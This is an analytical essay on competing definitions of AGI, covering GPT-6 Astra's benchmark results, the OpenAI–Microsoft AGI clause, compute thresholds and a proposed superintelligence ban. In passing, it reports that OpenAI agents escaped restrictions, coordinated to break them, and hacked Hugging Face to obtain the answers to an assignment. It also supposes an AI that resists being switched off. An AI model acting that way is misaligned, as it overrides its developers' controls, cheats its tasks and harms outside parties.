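OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and that its arrival "might be about this model". He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Android Authority noted that the company was not officially calling Astra AGI. The Chinese business site Huxiu reported that Sam Altman had called AGI an extremely poorly defined term shortly before the release.

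Brockman was vaguer still in his Stratechery interview before the announcement. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He also said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but that it had not turned out that way. A survey could test whether most people think their threshold has been crossed, but it would measure opinion, and respondents would have different thresholds in mind.

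Huang's post followed on 6 September. Four days later, AGI Society published a comparison of Astra's results with proposed tests of general intelligence, from Turing's imitation game to the Levels of AGI. It noted that Brockman, like Huang, had not specified a test, and wrote, "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

The results were very uneven. By OpenAI's figures, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office routines. For some older tests, including the imitation game, the comparison lists evidence from earlier GPT models but no new result for Astra.

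AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from a more capable internal model, and Astra helped only to formalise and check it.

The most widely quoted result, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depended on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, with a harness that used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. With this second harness, it scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

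It isn't obvious which harness makes the fairer comparison with people. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a model that can keep only its written notes is at a disadvantage. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. "Astra can learn any of these games" is nearly true if it means with some harness, but false if it means with the standard one.

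Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the older model had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still an enormous improvement. The article also reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July, from 30.2% to clearing every level. The date on which AI "passed" ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

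ARC Prize celebrated the result but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, its other co-founder, said the evidence for calling Astra AGI was lacking. Critics could reply that the foundation had promoted the test differently in the spring. Semafor reported then that ARC-AGI-3 would provide a warning when true AGI arrived, and ARC Prize had presented its data on human players as the "receipt" for its statement that AGI did not yet exist.

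These statements are compatible. If a system fails a game that ordinary people can learn, that disproves the claim that it can acquire any human skill, but passing every game does not confirm the claim. The foundation says it made this clear when it launched the test, and Chollet had certainly said the same about the first version in 2024.

### Which endpoints Astra meets

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and welcomed the way it writes down explicit rules for how an unfamiliar game works, an approach he had urged for years. He denied that success on ARC-AGI proved AGI and expected Astra to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. As far as he knew, no AI system had yet done any of the ten tasks in his 2024 bet with Miles Brundage. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus similarly object to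 treating high benchmark scores as evidence of real-world flexibility.

Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years ago. Like "Levels of AGI", he separates generality from level of ability, and he told Musser that the first large language models were general although they could barely write. A model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word of any text, and people can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. He and Peter Norvig took this position in 2023, so he can't have adjusted it to suit Astra. But taking any request is a much weaker requirement than handling every request reliably, so his endpoint replaces "can do all tasks" with something closer to "can attempt any task".

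In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester also concludes that AGI has arrived. Under the criteria it published in August 2025, an AGI must be able to teach itself, collaborate and build tools. Forrester finds that Astra only just passes two of the three and calls collaboration "the thin leg".

| Endpoint | Does Astra meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General models in the sense of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes | People can ask it for an open-ended range of things |
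| "Emerging AGI" in the Levels of AGI | Yes | The chatbots of 2023 already had this rating |
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Yes, in Forrester's judgement | It builds tools and learns within a session |
| "Competent AGI" in the Levels of AGI | Cannot tell | Nobody has settled which tasks to test |
| OpenAI's charter | Cannot tell | Nobody has settled how to count work or compared Astra with workers across the economy |
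| ARC Prize's "any skill a human can" | Not with the standard harness; otherwise cannot tell | It fails some games with that harness, and no test covers every skill |
| Every task better and more cheaply than workers (HLMI) | No | It cannot wire a house, for example |
| Bach's more efficient learner | No | It learned from far more text than any person reads |

Every endpoint that Astra clearly meets requires only some abilities or a fairly low level of performance. Astra fails the last two because a single counterexample is enough. People most often argue about the definitions in the middle, and more benchmark scores won't settle those arguments until somebody specifies what to count.

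By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores on ARC-AGI-3 of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for a version of Google's Gemini 4 and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The benchmark is now of little use for distinguishing the leading models or identifying what they still can't do.

### Driving to the Bay Area

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has a strong reply to the charge of moving the goalposts. He compares AGI to the Bay Area as a destination. Someone driving there from New York knows which way to go and that Chicago is too early to stop, but needs an address only when they get close. On this view, the arguments of 2026 are a sign that AI is approaching AGI, and people now ask for more precise definitions because AI is close enough for the details to matter.

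Much of the past vagueness about AGI was defensible. In 2010 it made little practical difference whether AGI meant matching the median adult or the median professional, because machines were far from both. Nobody could have known that the difference between two harnesses would matter either. Such differences matter more as machines get closer to these endpoints, which explains better than carelessness does why disagreement can grow as machines improve.

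The various meanings of AGI are much further apart, relative to the journey, than San Francisco and San Jose are on a drive from New York. The two cities are about 50 miles apart, and the drive is about 2,900 miles. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. Other definitions require machines that can do every task or every occupation, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and the second by 2116.

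AI can be well past an endpoint in mathematics and still short of it in office work, as Astra's scores suggest, so whether AI has reached the endpoint may have no single answer, even when the endpoint is defined exactly. The endpoint also shifts, because the list of "all valuable work" changes as machines take over parts of it.

Irving's comparison to a travel destination excuses a vague endpoint only while systems are far from it. Anyone who says that systems have reached the endpoint needs to define it precisely, and neither Brockman nor Huang did. Critics who wait to define it until someone claims it has been reached have no better excuse.

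### Telling refinement from evasion

The best way to judge a changed standard is to check whether its author announced the change before the result. ARC Prize does well by this measure because it said in advance that passing its tests would not prove AGI and that harder versions were coming. Huang does badly because he gave one modest definition in March and none in September.

Forrester complains that Marcus helped to develop one definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look to Forrester like superintelligence. But the bet dates from late 2024 and the definition from 2025, so Marcus did not invent the tasks to exclude Astra. It is still fair to complain that someone who has endorsed two standards can cite whichever gives the answer they prefer, unless they say beforehand which one decides the matter.

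Publishing criteria before a verdict does little to constrain it if the criteria are loose. Forrester published its criteria 13 months before its verdict, but the first stage requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision". That standard requires very little of the generality implied by the term "artificial general intelligence". It also leaves the verdict mostly to the judgement of Forrester, which sells planning advice to companies that wonder what AGI means for them.

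Some late changes are legitimate, because people learn what is wrong with a test only after a machine has passed it. The reason for such a change should be something other than the pass itself. Deep Blue's inability to do anything but play chess is such a reason, as is Gemini's suspicious knowledge of the colours. It also helps to check whether ordinary people would meet the new requirement. If they wouldn't, the author is no longer describing human-level intelligence and should say so. As with reworded safety thresholds, the author should also publish the verdict under the old standard.

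In September, ARC Prize reported that Astra had surpassed people by the measure it had chosen for ARC-AGI-3. With OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize admitted that it had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and promised to publish results from both harnesses in future.

For its next benchmark, the foundation is considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Most people can't do the first, and few would find the second easy. A system that failed such a benchmark might still pass the test Chollet described in 2024, which was whether anyone could devise a task that is easy for regular people but hard for AI.

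## Contracts and laws that depend on an endpoint

For almost seven years, Microsoft stood to lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a way to decide whether it had. They tried several, and in April 2026 published terms that no longer seem to depend on the answer. Legislators now face the same problem, with both money and prison sentences at stake.

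### The AGI clause

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from that announcement onwards. The public definition of AGI, in OpenAI's charter, requires systems to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". By public accounts, OpenAI's board would decide when a system met the definition.

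Outsiders could not have checked such a declaration, because the charter doesn't specify how to count work or which humans to beat. OpenAI also had a large stake in the decision, since the declaration would free it from obligations to its partner. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI handing its unhappy investors a cheque, parting ways with them and going back to running the company for the benefit of humanity.

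According to a December 2024 report in The Information, a 2023 agreement defined AGI by profit. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That total was about $100 billion.

The reported condition, that OpenAI's systems be able to make $100 billion, makes sense as a commercial term, because Microsoft would lose its rights only once those systems could earn enough to pay investors their full return. But it is an odd definition of AGI. A narrow system that designed one extremely successful drug might qualify, while a system that could do every job might not, if competitors offered the same thing for free. The condition is also hard to check. Auditors can confirm that a company has made $100 billion, but somebody would have to use forecasts of prices,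 costs and competition to estimate whether its systems could make that much.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new procedure. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would then have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

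The panel addressed the conflict of interest, since OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. It did less to make confirmation possible, because experts verifying a claim about "most economically valuable work" would still need details missing from the definition, unless the private contract supplied them. They would also have nothing to verify if OpenAI never made a declaration. The 2030 date was more useful because it guaranteed that at least one set of rights would end even if nobody ever agreed about AGI.

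On 27 February 2026 the companies stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. A contract should protect well against a shifting definition, because each party can hold the other to the text, but this text was private, so outsiders could not tell whether the unchanged definition used the charter's wording, the profit figure or something else.

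Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced the current terms. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. Aguilera Briones is more cautious and notes that the public documents don't include the companies' reasons or show whether the expert panel still has a role.

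| Terms | What the rights or payments depended on | Who decided | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AGI, as OpenAI defined it | OpenAI | Only that a declaration had happened |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI, by public accounts | Past profits, but not the ability to make future ones |
| October 2025 | Verified AGI, with a 2030 limit for research methods | OpenAI declares, a panel verifies | The panel's verdict and the date |
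| April 2026 | Dates in 2030 and 2032 | Nobody needs to | The date |

The April terms can be checked against a calendar, but they abandon the original clause's purpose. In 2019 OpenAI meant to license the technology it built before AGI and exclude AGI itself. The April announcement contains no such exclusion, so if OpenAI builds AGI in 2029, Microsoft will apparently have a licence to it.

In September, soon after the terms changed, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, his statement could have led to a dispute with Microsoft over whether it counted as a declaration of AGI.

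### "All", "most" and "a broad range"

Two companies can rewrite their contract whenever both want to. A law applies to people who had no part in writing it, and its wording has to work when they dispute it. Recent texts on very capable AI differ enormously in how much a system must be able to do before they apply:

| Text | What the system must do | Strength | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Outperform "all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | Nearly all tasks, all people | Signatories want a ban; no legal force |
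| US Senate bill S.2604, July 2025 | Have the potential to match or exceed human intelligence on most cognitive tasks | Most | A defence committee studies it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" | Many | Permanent ban, with up to 20 years in prison |
| The same bill's "precursor" traits | Show any one of six traits | One | No one may develop, possess, fund or deploy it |
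| EU AI Act, 2024 | Competently perform a "wide range of distinct tasks" | Many, with no human comparison | Documentation and other duties |

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter, has the strictest wording, which would be almost useless as a test in court. A prosecutor would have to show that a system beat the best human at nearly everything, and the defence could keep naming tasks at which a human still did better.

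A ban on developing superintelligence might avoid this problem, because a court could consider what a company was trying to build instead of what it had built. Some companies openly say that superintelligence is their goal. But they could stop saying so, and then somebody would again have to judge how close their systems were to superintelligence.

The signatories were not drafting a statute, so it would be unfair to expect a test that a court could apply. They set two conditions for lifting the ban, "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and "strong public buy-in", but gave no numerical threshold for either. In March 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the letter's demand in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. Six months later, Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and it set a much lower bar than the letter had.

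By contrast, very little depends on the definition of AGI in S.2604. According to BillTrack50's *US S2604* (2025), the bill would have the Secretary of Defense set up a committee to study progress towards AGI, its military uses and what adversaries might do with it. The committee would report by the end of January 2027, and its duties would end on 31 December 2027. "Most cognitive tasks" is as vague here as in any other definition, and "potential" makes it vaguer still, but a mistake would at worst lead some officials to study the wrong technology.

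The EU AI Act's wording is intentionally easy to meet. Its drafters wanted to regulate the chatbots and image generators already on sale, so they required "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks, but did not require the model to be better than people. Few people would dispute that the leading language models qualify, though some cases are borderline, such as a model that only transcribes speech but does so in a hundred languages.

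The Act also reserves stricter duties for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This endpoint is designed to move as the best models improve. A model at the frontier in 2024 would not meet it when compared with the best models of 2026, although the text of the law has not changed.

### The ban on superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, uses "broad range" to describe systems the bill would make illegal. The EU uses almost the same quantifier, "wide range," for nearly the opposite purpose, which is to bring existing models under regulation.

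Their definition counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first alternative also covers a system that somebody could "easily" modify to reach that level. This adds a "some way of using it" condition, so a developer could not clear a model by testing it only as sold, and would have to consider what other people could do with a better harness or a little more training.

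The sponsors have described the target in different ways. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the 3 September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence". Sanders told the Associated Press that he was worried about a system that "becomes smarter than human beings" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Under the summary, however, a system only has to match human performance. A system that equalled a typical adult at a few dozen kinds of office work could meet that definition without being what most people would call superintelligent.

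The precursor traits are the easiest standard to meet. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article by Del Schlangen, quotes the bill's definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Since a single trait is enough, a prosecutor would need only one good demonstration, whereas the open letter's wording would require a system to succeed at essentially everything.

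Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both capabilities are on the bill's list. Schlangen concedes that people could argue about whether doubling the pace of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but thinks "automate" is not open to the same dispute.

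The bill's phrase "automate research" could mean automating all of it or only parts of it. Anthropic's own threshold requires AI to "fully substitute" for its research staff, and the company said in November that no model was close to that. If the bill means any part, it probably covers every leading model and many far less capable ones. If it means the whole process, it has the same problem as other definitions that require "all tasks". The ambiguity matters to anyone facing 20 years in prison, especially since the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids.

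The sponsors rely more on recent events than on definitions. They point to a July incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. They also quote promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and argue that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. That charge is too sweeping, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards to models that they could not show to be below a threshold. But Anthropic weakened its commitments in February 2026, and such promises are a poor substitute for a law because companies can withdraw them.

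Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Some people in the industry agree that it needs to be stopped. Cappelletti quotes two who support the bill, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer supports it because he thinks the current path most likely ends in catastrophe.

There is also a good argument for the broad wording. A ban that applied only once a system outperformed everyone at everything would apply too late if such a system could resist being switched off. Aguilera Briones distinguishes definitions used to settle disputes, which must avoid false positives, from those used to trigger protection early, which can reasonably allow them. On that view, the bill's coverage of some harmless systems is an acceptable result of acting in time and need not be a drafting mistake.

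The harm from a false positive depends on what happens to a system that qualifies. The bill would temporarily pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and it would permanently ban superintelligence, with the agency supervising its destruction. False positives are much easier to accept under the pause than under the permanent ban, because the agency can let work on a harmless system resume. Congress could keep the broad wording for the pause and require stronger evidence for destruction or prison sentences.

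Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, similarly separates what he could accept in the bill from what he opposes. He could accept a temporary pause, perhaps even one of several years, and has wanted a federal AI agency since at least 2023. But he opposes the bill because the ban would be permanent and unilateral.

The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract Republican votes. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, which according to Schlangen mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in the United Kingdom also seeks a ban.

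### Counting operations

Legislators can avoid most of these arguments by regulating something they can count, such as the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers know roughly how many their training took. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models whose training took more than 10^26.

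For the simplest kind of language model, a common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just above the EU's threshold and well below California's.

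A compute threshold has a big practical advantage over a capability threshold. A developer plans its computing budget before training starts, so it can know in advance that a law will apply, and nobody has to test what the finished model can do. People can still disagree about which computation counts, because a developer may train a model further on practice problems after the first run, or use one model to write training text for another. SB 53 counts later training as well as the first run, and a recital to the EU Act also mentions the computation used to generate artificial training data.

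The effect of a fixed compute threshold also shifts, because better algorithms raise the level of ability at which it starts to apply. Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 10^25 in a little over two years. A law with a fixed threshold would by then miss models of the kind it was written to cover. This shift resembles the AI effect, which raises the standard for calling a machine intelligent.

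This has already happened at 10^26. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less training compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figures include the later stages of training and that many of the models used "considerably less". backslashN considers this bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous models might soon need only small ones.

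As another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied, "most" allows for exceptions. Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations, in which case California's threshold would still cover the models that matter most.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on the same day that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in that incident, OpenAI's agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment.

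Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for supporting a rule likely to cover more of its own products. But if efficiency triples each year, cutting the threshold to a tenth offsets only about two years of gains.

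A lower threshold also covers more models that nobody is worried about. As chips get cheaper, companies well behind the frontier will train models using more than 10^25 operations. The same threshold can therefore be too high for an efficient developer and too low for a wasteful one. McCandlish wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run. Regulators would then have to answer the capability questions that counting operations was supposed to avoid.

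Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But Kaplan points out that it is not affected by reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model's abilities could grow a lot while its loss stayed the same.

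Legislators can also plan for drift by making the threshold easy to change. The EU Act lets the European Commission update its threshold without a new law. SB 53 has a state department recommend changes to its definitions every year, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. A US Senate bill, S.2938, also starts at 10^26 but would let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition, subject to approval by Congress, according to a summary by Congress Docket. Making a threshold easier to update helps it keep up with algorithms, but also makes it easier for companies to lobby for changes that suit them.

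### Who writes, certifies and revises

Aguilera Briones's June 2026 paper offers a way to examine a definition before anyone attaches consequences to it. The method, called DAF-AGI, has two parts. The first rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test
- whether it requires breadth, in a way that nobody can adjust after seeing the results
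- whether it makes clear if a system has to act on its own goals
- whether it specifies the standard of comparison, such as which humans
- whether the same rule will mean the same thing in a few years

The method doesn't combine the ratings into a total, because a total would hide the disagreements. Aguilera Briones sorted definitions of AGI into five families and rated a leading example of each:

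| Family | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic, such as OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychological tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

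The paper's test claim, that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, passes under the first family but not under the last three. Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between "many" and "every". The claim and the definition based on psychological tests both refer to "a well-educated adult", but the claim is that AI beats that adult at many tasks, while the definition requires AI to match the adult in every one of ten broad abilities. A speaker can therefore meet only the easy definition and still benefit from the prestige of the demanding one.

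Regrouping the definitions gave the same result, but Aguilera Briones did both the regrouping and all the scoring. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and includes rules that others could use to repeat the exercise. Some verdicts also need updating. The "no" from the last family rested on a low 2025 score on ARC-AGI-2, which AI had largely mastered by July 2026.

The second part of the method doesn't depend on anybody's scoring. It is an audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone outside can check or appeal, and who may revise the rule. These are facts about institutions, and for several of the texts above they are easy to look up:

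| Condition | Who wrote it | Who decides whether it applies | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause, October 2025 | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI, then the expert panel | The two companies |
| EU threshold, 10^25 | EU legislators | The developer reports; the Commission can also designate models | The Commission |
| California threshold, 10^26 | State legislature | The developer, in the first instance | State legislature |
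| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, if it passed | Congress | A new federal agency, and courts in criminal cases | Congress |

Both compute thresholds rely heavily on the developer, which is usually the only party that knows the total compute. Laboratories generally keep this figure secret for competitive reasons, and IT之家 reports that outsiders had widely overestimated Anthropic's. A regulator could in principle check the figure, but only with access to the company's records.

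Aguilera Briones is most concerned about countries that adopt definitions written elsewhere. The 19 countries in a Latin American AI index produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of its AI investment, so their governments have little influence over the benchmarks and thresholds they import. Shared definitions let countries compare results and save small states the work of writing their own. Aguilera Briones accepts this, but wants those states to have enough expertise to dispute an imported definition and refuse later changes to it.

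OpenAI and Microsoft could drop the endpoint in their contract once they both preferred dates. A government that had copied the training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations into its own law would, before changing it, have to find out that capable models fell below it. In 2026, it could have learned this about Claude only because Anthropic chose to publish the compute figure.

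## Testable replacements and what each gives up

Finding a better endpoint than "all tasks" means replacing a vague idea with an exact one. Rudolf Carnap called this explication in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). One of his examples was the word "fish", which once covered whales in everyday speech. Zoologists introduced a narrower concept that excludes whales. It doesn't match the old word, but it let them say much more about the animals it covers.

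Carnap wanted a replacement to stay close to the old concept, to be exact, to support many general statements, and to be as simple as those requirements allow. He thought a replacement could be more or less satisfactory for a purpose, but not right or wrong. A replacement for "AGI" that helps a labour ministry plan for unemployment might be useless to a laboratory that wants to know what its model still can't do.

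Every replacement for "all tasks" gives something up. These questions help to find out what:

- What result would count as a yes?
- What result would count as a no?
- Who can check?
- What does the replacement leave out?
- How soon will it saturate, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to tell them apart?

### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It makes this vague phrase exact using Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. The definition uses ten broad abilities from the classification, each weighted at 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI.

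| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
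| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total score can hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for storing memories would score 90%, even though it couldn't recall the ending of a novel it was shown the day before. *A Definition of AGI* warns about this case and recommends publishing all ten scores.

The 100% endpoint doesn't have this problem. No ability can add more than 10%, so a system reaches 100% only with full marks for all ten. This definition also requires "all", but the list is closed, and a single zero disproves a claim that a system meets it. Reporting only the lowest of the ten scores would also reveal the zero, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score 0%, which would hide the large improvement between them.

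The zero for memory depends partly on what testers allow. AI products often get around poor memory by searching old documents or rereading a very long conversation. Hendrycks and his co-authors call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide a missing ability. That seems right for a system that has to relearn a project every morning. But people also keep diaries, and it's hard to distinguish a workaround from an ability. Writing out each step of an argument before answering could count as a workaround for weak reasoning too.

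The definition describes tasks and gives examples instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so anybody can do the grading, and testers can switch to better questions when old ones leak into training data. But two graders may reach different totals. The paper also says that solving its printed examples isn't enough to show that a system can do a task, so each grader has to decide how many more to try. The individual abilities therefore still contain an open-ended "all", though it causes fewer problems there than in a definition that requires all tasks.

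The 57% score is not a reliable measure of the models of late 2026. In August, the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the original scores. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better with a good harness, especially on memory, but highly doubted it would reach full marks on every ability.

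### Ten faculties and a human sample

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues proposed a different list of ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

The larger difference is in how they would score a system. Testers would keep the tasks private, have an outside party audit them, and vary their difficulty and format. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to their representative sample of adults with an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the sample the system beats in each faculty.

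A score at the 60th percentile for reasoning shows what share of adults would do better, while the earlier percentages, such as 7% out of 10%, do not. Percentile scores also cost far more to produce, because somebody has to recruit and test all those adults.

Reaching a given percentile on every faculty is harder than reaching it on any one. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match "at least 50% of the human sample", which is true of each faculty separately. But only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten if the faculties were unrelated, compared with half if they were perfectly correlated. Real human abilities fall somewhere in between, so most of the sample would fail a test that seems to require only average ability.

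Burnell and colleagues don't name a profile that would mean AGI, but they do say that a system that lags behind people in any faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence". Their proposal can therefore clearly show that a system is not AGI, but can confirm that one is only with qualifications. It is also mostly a plan so far. The profiles they published belong to hypothetical systems, and they found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

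### Is a pass necessary, or sufficient?

If a system scores 100% on the first list, or beats the median on everything in the second, it's unclear whether it must be an AGI, or whether every AGI would have to pass.

A score of 100% can't be necessary for general intelligence in the ordinary sense. A deaf professor would lose most or all of the 10% for auditory processing, but nobody would doubt her general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* partly concedes this when it describes 100% as the score of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is a much higher standard than being a well-educated adult. A machine might similarly lack some human ability and compensate for it effectively.

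Todd doubts that 100% would be sufficient, because any list will omit abilities that are hard to benchmark. Knowing when to abandon a failing project might be one. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists 16 broad abilities in the psychologist Kevin McGrew's fuller map, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and his co-authors, McGrew among them, deliberately left out physical abilities.

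Showing that a system has an ability also doesn't show that it can do a job. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) says that a score can describe how a system did on a test, represent an underlying capacity, predict other results or guide a decision, and that each use needs its own evidence. Psychologists have spent decades checking which test scores predict how people do at school and at work, but those findings may not hold for machines, whose strengths correlate differently. Burnell and colleagues agree that research still has to show how their faculties relate to practical work, and say that anyone deploying a system should also test it on the actual job.

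Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, offers a mathematical reason for thinking that a finite set of tests might be enough. Imagine all possible test batteries as points in a space, with similar batteries close together. If a system's score changes smoothly across the space, then for an untested battery B and a tested one B′:

|score on B − score on B′| ≤ L × distance between B and B′

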